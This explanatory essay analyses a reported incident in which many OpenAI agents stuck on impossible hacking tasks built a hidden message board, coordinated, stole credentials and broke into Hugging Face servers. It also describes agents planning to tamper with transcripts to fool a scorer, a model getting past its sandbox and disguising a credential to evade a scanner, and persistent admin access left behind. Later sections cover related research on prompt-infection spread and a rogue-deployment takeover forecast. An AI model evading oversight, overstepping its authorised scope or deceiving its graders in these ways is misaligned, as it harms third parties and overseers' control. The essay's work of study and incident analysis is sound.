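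Longer runs may explain part of the 47-fold difference. An agent that solves its task can stop early, while one that can't may continue for days. OpenAI gave its agents a range of limits on reasoning, some far above those in its products, and found that agents with higher limits were more likely to take part in the message board. A longer run gives an agent more chances to come across the board, even if its inclination to probe never changes. But OpenAI also reports that its agents rarely gave up and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they worked, which suggests that the inclination grows as permitted ideas run out. A lower limit would help in either case, but the test would then measure less well what a patient attacker could do with the model.

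OpenAI had trained the research model behind the breach to be unusually persistent and to collaborate with other agents. METR estimates that this model powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. These shares don't show how much more likely the research model was to attack, because they also depend on how many runs each model had.

OpenAI discussed part of the problem in its August summary, under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". An agent with no accepted way to report that a task is impossible can only fail or keep trying. Anthropic's trial of a penalty-free exit suggests that operators should offer one before an agent starts looking for other ways to pass.

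### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI says the agents carried out the attack because they were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

METR had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 were interested in both. The analysing agents also assigned each of the 100 a main motive, which was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

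METR's account is more convincing given what the agents already knew. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had been told to use only the specified flaw and that any other approach would fail. After reading ExploitGym's published paper, they also believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They hoped to learn how this check worked from records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, so that they could make their answer look legitimate.

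The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get past a check they believed the scorer performed. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. If the agents had known this, they would have had much less reason to attack, but OpenAI might have recorded a false breakthrough on tasks that no model had ever solved.

The threat of a check didn't stop the agents from cheating, and it gave them a reason to hide what they had done. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, which often ran to many millions of tokens. Earlier estimates were around 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria and counted some other forms of tampering with the scorer.

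Many agents had no definite idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. METR's analysis tagged 44 of the 100 with opportunistic exploration. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that it might find other agents' hidden logs, and that even logs of failed attempts could contain something new. OpenAI's training had rewarded a similar habit of searching whatever the agent could reach when it was stuck.

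### Whether a hacking test explains the behaviour

Some commentators thought the agents had simply done what a hacking test asks. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denied that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, was somewhat reassured that the system had not set itself a goal and was only trying to cheat on a test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* notes, among other mitigating factors, that a cybersecurity test naturally suggests hacking.

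Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that breaking into another firm's systems was clearly not an acceptable way to pass the test. He and Woodward mostly disagree about whether "rogue" should describe an agent that pursues an assigned goal by forbidden means. Woodward also called the agent's method cheating, and Hobbhahn did not claim that the model had developed malicious goals.

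The transcripts support Hobbhahn's view that those means were forbidden. METR found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A third called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, which shows that the test didn't force the others to take part. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help others, which is hard to describe as only trying to cheat on a test.

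Tasks that involve no hacking offer another way to judge the hacking explanation. On 20 July, the day before it announced the breach, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a report on its internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The report doesn't say whether this model was related to the one behind the July breach.

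In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, even though its sandbox was supposed to block outside access. It spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and published its method. Earlier models had given up on the submission when they faced the same restrictions.

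OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several participants had already seen it, and six later records cite it. One of those records came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark. The information did no obvious harm, but OpenAI couldn't take it back.

In another case, the model was trying to solve a problem when it noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions. It tried to recover those solutions from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

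In the speedrun, OpenAI had specifically told the model not to post on GitHub, and the sandbox enforced the same limit. The benchmark's more general instructions called for a submission there. This conflict may explain why the model tried to use GitHub, but not why it spent an hour getting past the sandbox.

These cases suggest that this behaviour does not require a hacking test. They also count against OpenAI's description of the July breach as an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The agent with the spreadsheet tried to exploit the package store four days before any agent left a note there. The speedrun task was solvable, and the model had improved on earlier results before it looked for a way out.

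The hacking test may still explain how far the agents went. The long-horizon model published a training method, whereas the agents in July took over another company's servers. Their original task required them to break into software, and OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model on impossible hacking and non-hacking tasks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

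### What production instructions change

The ExploitGym agents worked under short, generic system prompts. After the breach, OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt from Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. OpenAI elsewhere attributes what appears to be the same hundredfold reduction to ChatGPT's harness and prompt.

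If the result holds up, the habit depends heavily on how an operator sets up the agent, and operators can change the setup much faster than they can retrain a model. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference. OpenAI also doesn't name the models it tested. It stopped all use of the model that drove the breach on 25 July, and a less persistent model might be easier to restrain.

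A hundredfold reduction can also leave a lot of misbehaviour in a large test. If 5 per cent of runs would otherwise attack something out of scope, the reduction leaves 1 run in 2,000, or 10 runs in a test of 20,000. In July, a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and passed them to the others. OpenAI hasn't reported whether the production prompt still works when an agent reads messages from agents that have already joined an attack.

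In earlier research, METR found in 2025 that telling models not to reward hack had a negligible effect, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*. This and OpenAI's finding can both be true, because METR studied older models that exploited bugs to raise their scores, while OpenAI measured attacks on infrastructure. A model may recognise an attack as forbidden more readily than a shortcut. But the long-horizon model disregarded a clear instruction to post only to Slack.

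Agents may press against the boundary partly because their runs are long. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and the company says that training its long-horizon model to remember them helped the model stay within its limits for longer. Similarly, in Anthropic's trials with Mythos 5, a reminder to stay in scope worked much less often after the model had taken a few more turns. A production prompt that works in a short test therefore also needs testing on runs that last for days.

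OpenAI also ran Codex's reviewer model on records of the July attack and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Those records can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked. When the scanner blocked the long-horizon model, the model looked for a way around it.

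## How separate agents in one environment began to cooperate

An action that an agent rarely takes in one run can become likely across thousands of runs. The formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, gives the chance of at least one escape in N independent runs, where p is the chance of escape in each run. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one escape is 63 per cent across 10,000 runs and 95 per cent across 30,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments.

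### Copies of one model, and messages between them

The formula assumes that runs succeed or fail independently, but copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and the same blind spots. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model can spot a certain flaw. If it can, each run has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it and escaping, and if it can't, no run ever escapes. The average chance per run is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that any of 10,000 runs escapes falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the model can spot the flaw, though, about 100 of those runs escape. A long period without escapes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because once 300 runs of this model have missed the flaw, another 9,700 add very little information.

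Messages between agents change the odds much more. Suppose that an escape takes two discoveries, and that each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. An isolated agent has to make both, so the chance that any of 10,000 isolated agents escapes is

1 − (1 − p²)ᴺ ≈ 1 per cent.

If the agents share what they find, one can make the first discovery and another the second. The chance that the group has both is

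(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)² ≈ 99.99 per cent.

This assumes that every agent can read and use what the others write. Copies of one model may come close to that. METR often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, and suggested that similar models working on similar tasks share a lot of unstated context.

### From notes to a message board

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left the first known note in the package store. It needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach and reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it, so it asked whoever found the note to upload the file. The next day, other agents probing the store found similar notes and began leaving their own. By 26 June, according to OpenAI, agents were using notes to give one another explicit instructions for making the store send requests.

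The store that OpenAI brought online on 6 July was empty, so all the old messages were gone. But OpenAI had trained its internal research model while the old board existed, and agents running that model were communicating again by 8 July.

Agents started at least two boards that day. By 17:00 UTC, some were exchanging messages through one feature of the store. Another agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, didn't know about these messages. It had discovered that it could create folders in another part of the store and spent hours testing whether this could help it, but eventually concluded that its task was impossible. It had also noticed that other agents used the store, so at about 23:00 it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. OpenAI dates the first write to this board to 16:01, but METR says the agent posted its request seven hours after learning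 to create folders, so OpenAI's time may refer to one of the earlier tests.

Others found the folder quickly. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one of them reasoned. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. More agents arrived when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. METR sorted them by type:

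| What the agents posted, 7–13 July | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans and holds | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

These counts are approximate, because METR used simple text-matching rules and left about 75,000 entries unsorted. Most of those are probably pieces of files. A folder name can hold only a little text, so agents split each file across the names of hundreds or thousands of folders and wrote programs to reassemble it.

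### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent announced that it had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 decided that the new agent should take over its research. It compressed its notes and posted them in pieces, which allowed the research to continue after PHASEONE10841 stopped. The new agent skipped work that the notes showed was already done.

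The successor sent other agents hundreds of assignments, most of them aimed at making a cheated answer look legitimate to the scorer. METR estimates that it sent close to 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents METR chose at random, 9 had at some point received work that began with the successor. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

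No person had put this agent in charge. Its larger budget and its predecessor's notes may have helped it take charge, but it could coordinate only the agents that accepted its assignments.

The agents also invented conventions as they needed them. They began their messages with the same two letters, which kept them at the top of the store's reverse-alphabetical listing. The listing soon became too long to read comfortably. On 9 July, an agent created a folder as a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first mailbox. This time a few others left messages, and after about eight hours a different agent copied the arrangement. The copy eventually held 124 entries.

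Other conventions kept agents from interfering with one another. An agent could declare itself the owner of a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. One team had a shared file that only the file's owner was allowed to write to. When the file disappeared and the owner stopped responding, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

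The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a request to hold off.

On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an unwanted action. Agents had no way to check who had written a message on the board, so they began signing important ones with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

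### Risking a run for the group

The agents tried to learn how the scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. Agent 49903 proposed leaving behind a small program that would detect the scorer and report to the board. The program might disrupt the scoring and cause the agent that left it to fail the task, and that agent would never see the report. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it anyway. Some set off false alarms and apologised to the others. 49903 prepared a more ambitious version, then deleted it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own score too high.

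The successor revived the project and appointed recruiters to find volunteers with little budget left. On 11 July, one recruit's program sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. At least six other agents had helped prepare it.

Other experiments were riskier for the agents that ran them. Some agents tried to disable their own target, the software they were supposed to break into, hoping that a modified version would replace it. If no replacement came, they would almost certainly fail their task. One coordinator told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another volunteer, KAM1196A, promised to run a test and then tried to delay it. A recruiter wrote "please honor commit" and argued that the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead, though METR couldn't confirm that it did. Earlier, another agent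 had been urged to force its environment to restart and had tried to do so. It never reported back, and within about ten minutes others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

METR describes these choices as altruistic, but they may have cost the agents little. Let s be an agent's chance of passing if it doesn't take part, n the number of agents that would benefit, δ the increase in each one's chance of passing, and w the weight it gives to another agent's success compared with its own. If taking part means failing its own task, the agent should do so only when

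wnδ > s.

Many volunteers believed the scorer would fail them because they had already seen the flag the group had calculated. Their chance of passing, s, was therefore close to zero, and even a very small w would be enough to justify volunteering. Suppose a test would raise the chances of 300 agents by one percentage point each. A volunteer with a 1 per cent chance of passing should agree if w is above about 0.003, but one with a 90 per cent chance should agree only if w is above 0.3. Agent 49903 thought its own answer would probably pass, and it backed out. Another agent gave up a very large remaining budget, but only after reasoning that its prospects might already be near zero.

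The agents did show some concern for others. They freely posted discoveries that brought them no benefit, and METR didn't notice any agent steering others towards its own task while avoiding the shared work.

### Joining the attack and refusing

Early on 11 July, about 20 per cent of the agents active on the board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR counts preparation, such as looking for leaked credentials, as taking part. Then 38148c, the agent that had found working credentials the day before, got a Hugging Face server to reveal files. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it. Participation rose to more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that METR counted as active in this period, though some took part only briefly. Across the whole episode, the share was lower, at about 700 of 1,200 agents, probably because many of the others had stopped before the attack or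 arrived after its peak.

Most agents seem to have joined without being told to. Among the 100 agents whose motives METR had analysed, 25 cited a direct assignment or a division of labour, and 21 cited a wish to help peers. Agents typically read about the breakthrough, stopped what they were doing and started on an open part of the work.

METR describes one agent that concluded another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to reach hidden records. It called this malicious activity and decided to take no part in it. A second agent found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it kept using the stolen credentials.

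The group also restrained one of its members. An agent working from the hijacked container of a Modal customer found that it could send email from there. It wanted to ask the researcher who owned a private dataset for access, so it first asked the board for consent or a veto. 38148c, which had itself broken into a company's servers, vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating or deceiving a person into giving access. The first agent then dropped the plan.

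Refusals like these could do little to stop the attack. Even if nine in ten of the 533 agents had refused, more than 50 would have remained. A single agent could have done more by alerting a person. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered this, but none that tried. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. One agent saw a private key in the logs and called for urgent containment, but it sent the warning to the board.

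### What the group could and could not do

The group's clearest advantage over a lone agent was that it could learn from events after a run had ended. However capable an agent was, it couldn't read a report from the scorer once it had stopped, but its peers could. The group could also carry on after an experiment destroyed the run of the agent that tried it. The system sometimes reset an agent's environment and erased part of its memory, but agents began backing up their notes to the board, so the group kept findings that individual agents would have lost.

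METR believes that a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-lived one, would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones. It cautions that no experiment has tested this, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

The group never found a general way to fool the scorer. Agents built modified targets that were easier to break into and got some of them into the store, but METR never saw the system deliver one in place of the original. The agents also looked for a pattern in the resets, but their confident predictions were wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face didn't give them the information they wanted about the scorer.

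Their largest mistake was believing that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Sharing information didn't correct this belief and probably spread it, since PHASEONE10841's notes passed it to the successor, which organised much of the later work around it. The setup also kept the agents from seeing evidence against it, because any agent that submitted the calculated flag and passed would have stopped running before it could tell the others.

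At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs. The eleven agents that an AI model had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were all gone by early that morning. Activity dropped. It is hard to say how much losing the coordinators contributed, because many ordinary participants also stopped and the attack had produced little of use. The board remained, and after 13 July new agents found it and adopted the practice of signing messages.

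### How far training explains the cooperation

OpenAI deliberately trains its leading models to work together. When a model has the official collaboration tool, it can start a few helper agents, divide a task among them and exchange information. OpenAI particularly emphasized collaboration when training the internal research model.

OpenAI reviewed past training and found that, in rare cases, agents had also improvised ways to communicate when the tool was switched off. An agent would write a note to shared infrastructure, often as a reminder to itself or to test something. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were present and start using the same place to communicate. Training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI believes it spread from exercises in which collaboration was allowed and useful.

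In one training run that contributed to the research model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation, since agents seem to have learned to do more with a channel once they had one. The rise could also reflect growing ability, because more capable agents have more useful information to share.

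In a rough comparison, agents running the research model seem to have joined the attack about twice as often, once on the board, as agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR searched transcripts for use of the main board and found 1,074 agents running the research model and 122 running GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the attackers. That would be about 35 agents, or 29 per cent of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the set, compared with about 62 per cent for the research model. The two groups may also have differed in their budgets and start times, so training may not explain the whole gap.

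Training in collaboration probably made the agents more willing to answer messages from unfamiliar agents and follow their instructions. But the agents also had similar aims, since most were stuck on tasks they couldn't solve and expected the same scorer to judge them. A cheat that worked for one would help nearly all of them. Separating these causes would require repeating the test with a model that had no training in collaboration, or giving each agent a different scorer. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model after the incident, even for its own researchers.

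### The investigators' method and its limits

Much of this account depends on work that METR and Redwood Research did in three two-day visits. They started the first with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the board. By the second they had about 285 transcripts, but a check showed that these covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack, and they still weren't sure how sophisticated the coordination was. OpenAI then provided a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300.

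To test whether this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They found the likely author of 99 and the exact action that produced 93. With one miss in 100, the true share of messages traceable to an author could be as low as about 95 per cent, so the set probably includes nearly all the agents that mattered. However, many transcripts have gaps, and METR estimates that it saw slightly more than 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

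OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July as the period to investigate, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreed questions didn't include how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

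OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. Critics argue that an investigation on these terms shouldn't be called independent. Readers can judge the report better because METR disclosed the terms, but they still can't see what OpenAI removed.

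A more serious problem for the account of roles and teamwork is that it depends on analysis by AI. Nobody could read all 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens each, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent submitted a code change under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found no instance of its AI analysts lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

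METR worries that its analysts may have made the agents' cooperation look more impressive than it was. This risk is smaller for the number of messages and the spread of signatures, which anyone with the board's data could recount. The figure of 700 attackers and the descriptions of motives depend more on the analysts' judgment.

### Ajeya Cotra's interpretation and its critics

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR staff members on the investigation, published a personal assessment the week the report came out. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and some incidental notes. After seeing the scale of the cooperation, she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that keep running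 inside an AI company without its knowledge. These copies could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, and they might eventually control the company's AI development.

Some readers asked how a takeover could happen within six months, since most of the ways they could imagine would need abilities that AI systems are unlikely to have by then. Cotra's six-month forecast, however, covers only the first step. Others thought "rogue" was the wrong word for agents that were trying very hard to finish a task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. One asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on a machine with no connections.

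Her "more than halfway" has no defined scale, so nobody can check it. The evidence for her narrower forecast is mixed. A rogue deployment would need agents that tried to keep running and stay hidden. These agents directed almost all their deception at the scorer, and METR found very little reasoning about how to hide from people. They were also working to pass their tests, which gave them no obvious reason to keep running afterwards.

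But some of their work lasted. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access to it. They could do this without having taken part in the original break-in or kept any program running since then. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

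## What closed populations do in simulations and experiments

OpenAI's agents built their message board by accident, and nobody can rerun the episode with one condition changed. Since about 1990, researchers have run repeatable experiments on groups of programs in closed worlds, although these worlds are much simpler than a laboratory's network.

### Digital evolution

In 1990 the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated world of short programs that copied themselves and competed for processor time and memory. He made the copying unreliable so that offspring would differ from their parents, and the system removed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing, though Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting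 it. Some programs lost their own copying code and ran their neighbours' code instead, which made them shorter and faster to copy. Others evolved immunity to these parasites, and the parasites evolved ways around it. Some programs helped one another reproduce, and cheats then evolved that took processor time from them.

Ray wrote Tierra's programs for a virtual computer that nobody had built in hardware, to stop them from spreading like computer viruses (University of Delaware Messenger, 1992). On any real machine they were only data. When he later planned a version that would run across the internet, he proposed in *Containment* (Ray, 1995) that simulation software, which didn't evolve, should carry every message between sites and limit how much each program could send. He compared this to email, where nobody can control the people who write the messages but the messages are harmless in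 transit.

Neither protection works for language-model agents, because these agents write code that real computers run and may treat messages they read as instructions.

In another experiment, in a system called Avida, digital organisms evolved to behave differently when they were being tested. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

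Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but rates still rose, because organisms now performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. Suppose that an organism performs such a task with probability t. It passes the test with probability 1 − t and later benefits in proportion to t, so its average gain is proportional to

t(1 − t),

which is greatest when t is one half. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The organisms had no idea that anyone was testing them. Deleting those that failed was enough to favour those that behaved differently under test.

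One program can also change the results of a whole population. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment on automatic software repair in which many candidate programs suddenly received perfect scores although they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files that held the correct answers, and without them the scorer passed every candidate. The story is one of 32 in a collection whose organisers chose them from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection shows that such things can happen but not how often.

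### Conventions that nobody assigned

Language models start with much more knowledge than Tierra's programs did. In 2023, Generative Agents placed agents built on a language model in a simulated town, where observers could follow each one on a map and see its actions as emojis. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a survey, notes that the builders of such worlds can define the agents' relationships, rules and social norms. This makes it hard to tell which behaviors the group developed and which its designers built in.

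Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, removed almost all of that background. In groups of 24 agents running the same model, two randomly chosen agents at each step picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five games, and its prompt didn't mention a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 reached agreement at a similar speed.

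Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and 56.3 per cent of the time by the third. The agents had begun to respond unevenly to equivalent histories. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time, while an agent with the letters reversed chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time.

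Feedback between agents can turn a small lead like this into unanimity, because each agent's choice becomes part of what others remember. As a simplified example, suppose that each agent uses whichever letter at least three of its last five partners used. If a share x of the population uses M, the share in the next round is

10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵.

M rises from 56.3 per cent to 62, 71, 85 and 97 per cent over the first four rounds, and passes 99.9 per cent in the fifth. A test of one agent without memory would show no preference.

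### How a minority overturns a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few agents could change a convention after a group had settled on it. They added agents that always used the other letter. These agents had little effect until their number passed a threshold, above which everyone else switched.

The same simplified rule has a threshold of this kind. Let c be the share of agents committed to the new letter, and y the share of the remaining agents who currently use it. A randomly chosen partner then uses the new letter with probability

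x = c + (1 − c)y,

and the formula above gives the next value of y. If 15 agents in 100 are committed, the new letter never gets beyond about 6 per cent of the others. If 20 are committed, it reaches about 99 per cent of them within eleven rounds. The tipping point is at about 16.5 per cent, and someone watching a group just below it would see a stable convention.

In real models, the committed share needed to tip a group ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The lower figure represents a single agent in groups of 48. The agents in those groups also had shorter memories, so the two extremes aren't strictly comparable. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

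Experiments with people suggest that a minority can change a group's convention once it makes up about 25 per cent of the group. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment with ten groups, in which bots making up 15 to 35 per cent of a group promoted a new name. An operator can't assume that the human figure applies to agents, or that a figure measured with one model will hold for the next.

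Critics have argued that these results may be artefacts, because a model might reproduce patterns from its training data, which include published work on this kind of game. They also called it trivial that an agent keeps using a word after the rules have discarded the alternatives. Ashery's team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this rule is standard in experiments with both people and machines and doesn't explain the collective bias or the tipping points.

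The reply answers the charge of triviality well. It is harder to rule out that the models had learned to expect agreement, though thresholds ranging from 2 to 67 per cent would be odd if they were repeating the published human result. Ashery and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the prompts and models used. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that group effects can arise from agents that look neutral when tested alone, but weak evidence for any particular threshold.

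### Cooperation when breaking ranks pays

In the letter game, nobody gains by breaking the convention. Collusion is harder to sustain, because a company that has agreed to keep prices high can earn more by secretly undercutting the others. A shared fishery creates a similar temptation. Each agent gains by catching more, but if they all do, the fish run out.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studied five agents managing a shared fishery. The agents could propose and vote on rules, and the software enforced the results. They could fine members for excessive catches, move resources between members or expel someone. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the rate of whole-group survival by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to support all five, the advantage disappeared.

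The experiment shows that cooperation observed under easy conditions may not last when resources run short. A group that can punish cheating could also maintain an agreement that its operators would oppose. But the researchers gave these agents their rule-making tools, and the agents used them openly, so the experiment doesn't show that agents will collude unprompted.

*Emergence World* (2026) followed simulated societies for 15 days and found four outcomes. In stable societies, agents kept proposing and voting on rules, nobody dropped out, and violations stayed near zero. Others collapsed, with fewer than half of the original agents still operating, usually after a sharp rise in violations. In a third group, all the agents survived but developed elaborate shared stories with no basis in their world, and violations accumulated throughout. The remaining societies were paralyzed. Their agents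 didn't vote or achieve anything together, but they had so few violations that they would look almost as successful as the stable societies if judged by violations alone.

### When each affected agent affects more than one other

False or malicious content can spread through a population even if most agents have no contact with its source. *Prompt Infection*, a 2024 experiment summarised in the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), found that a compromised agent could copy a malicious prompt and pass it to the agents connected to it. In other work covered by the survey, researchers gave agents false knowledge and made them more persuasive. These agents generated evidence for the false knowledge and eventually misled the whole community. The effects lasted longer when an attack reached the agents' stored memories.

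The reproduction number, R, is the average number of others that one infected agent infects. If an agent meets k others and infects each with probability p, then

R = kp.

The infection tends to grow when R is greater than 1, that is, when k is greater than 1/p. *Mind Viruses* (2026) measured p separately at each step along a chain, because a message may become less persuasive as agents retell it. An infected agent talked to several new agents in parallel, and another model judged which of them had become infected. At the 16 per cent infection rate in one of the paper's examples, an agent would have to meet at least seven others for the idea to keep spreading. Every agent had its own isolated sandbox, but the idea travelled through permitted conversation, so better isolation of their code would not have stopped it.

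Operators can slow the spread by cutting off or resetting affected agents. If they clean a share γ of infected agents in each cycle, and each infected agent infects kp others in that time, the number infected is multiplied at first by

1 − γ + kp.

With four contacts and a 20 per cent infection rate, kp is 0.8. If operators clean half of the infected agents per cycle, the multiplier is 1.3, and one infection becomes about 14 after ten cycles. If they clean nine in ten, the multiplier is 0.9 and the infection dies out.

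*AgentWorm* (2026) uses a model of this type to project how an attack might spread, including a scenario in which operators clean half of the infected agents each cycle. It assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that contacts mattered a great deal. In one run with the language model Kimi K2.6, 20 of 23 infections traced back to a single starting agent, directly or through other agents. The study also measured superspreading, where a few infected agents infect many others and most infect few or none.

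Superspreading makes a short test misleading. Suppose nine in ten infected agents infect nobody and one in ten infects twenty others. The average, R, is two, which is high enough for an epidemic, yet nine in ten tests that start with one infected agent will end with no spread. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that operators have to estimate R for each deployment and can't infer it from a test of how often one agent causes harm. It also suggests that a shared resource can expose otherwise independent agents to one agent's rare mistake, as OpenAI's package store did.

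### Six agents with email, memory and a command line

Simulated societies leave out most of the tools that make agents useful. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail.

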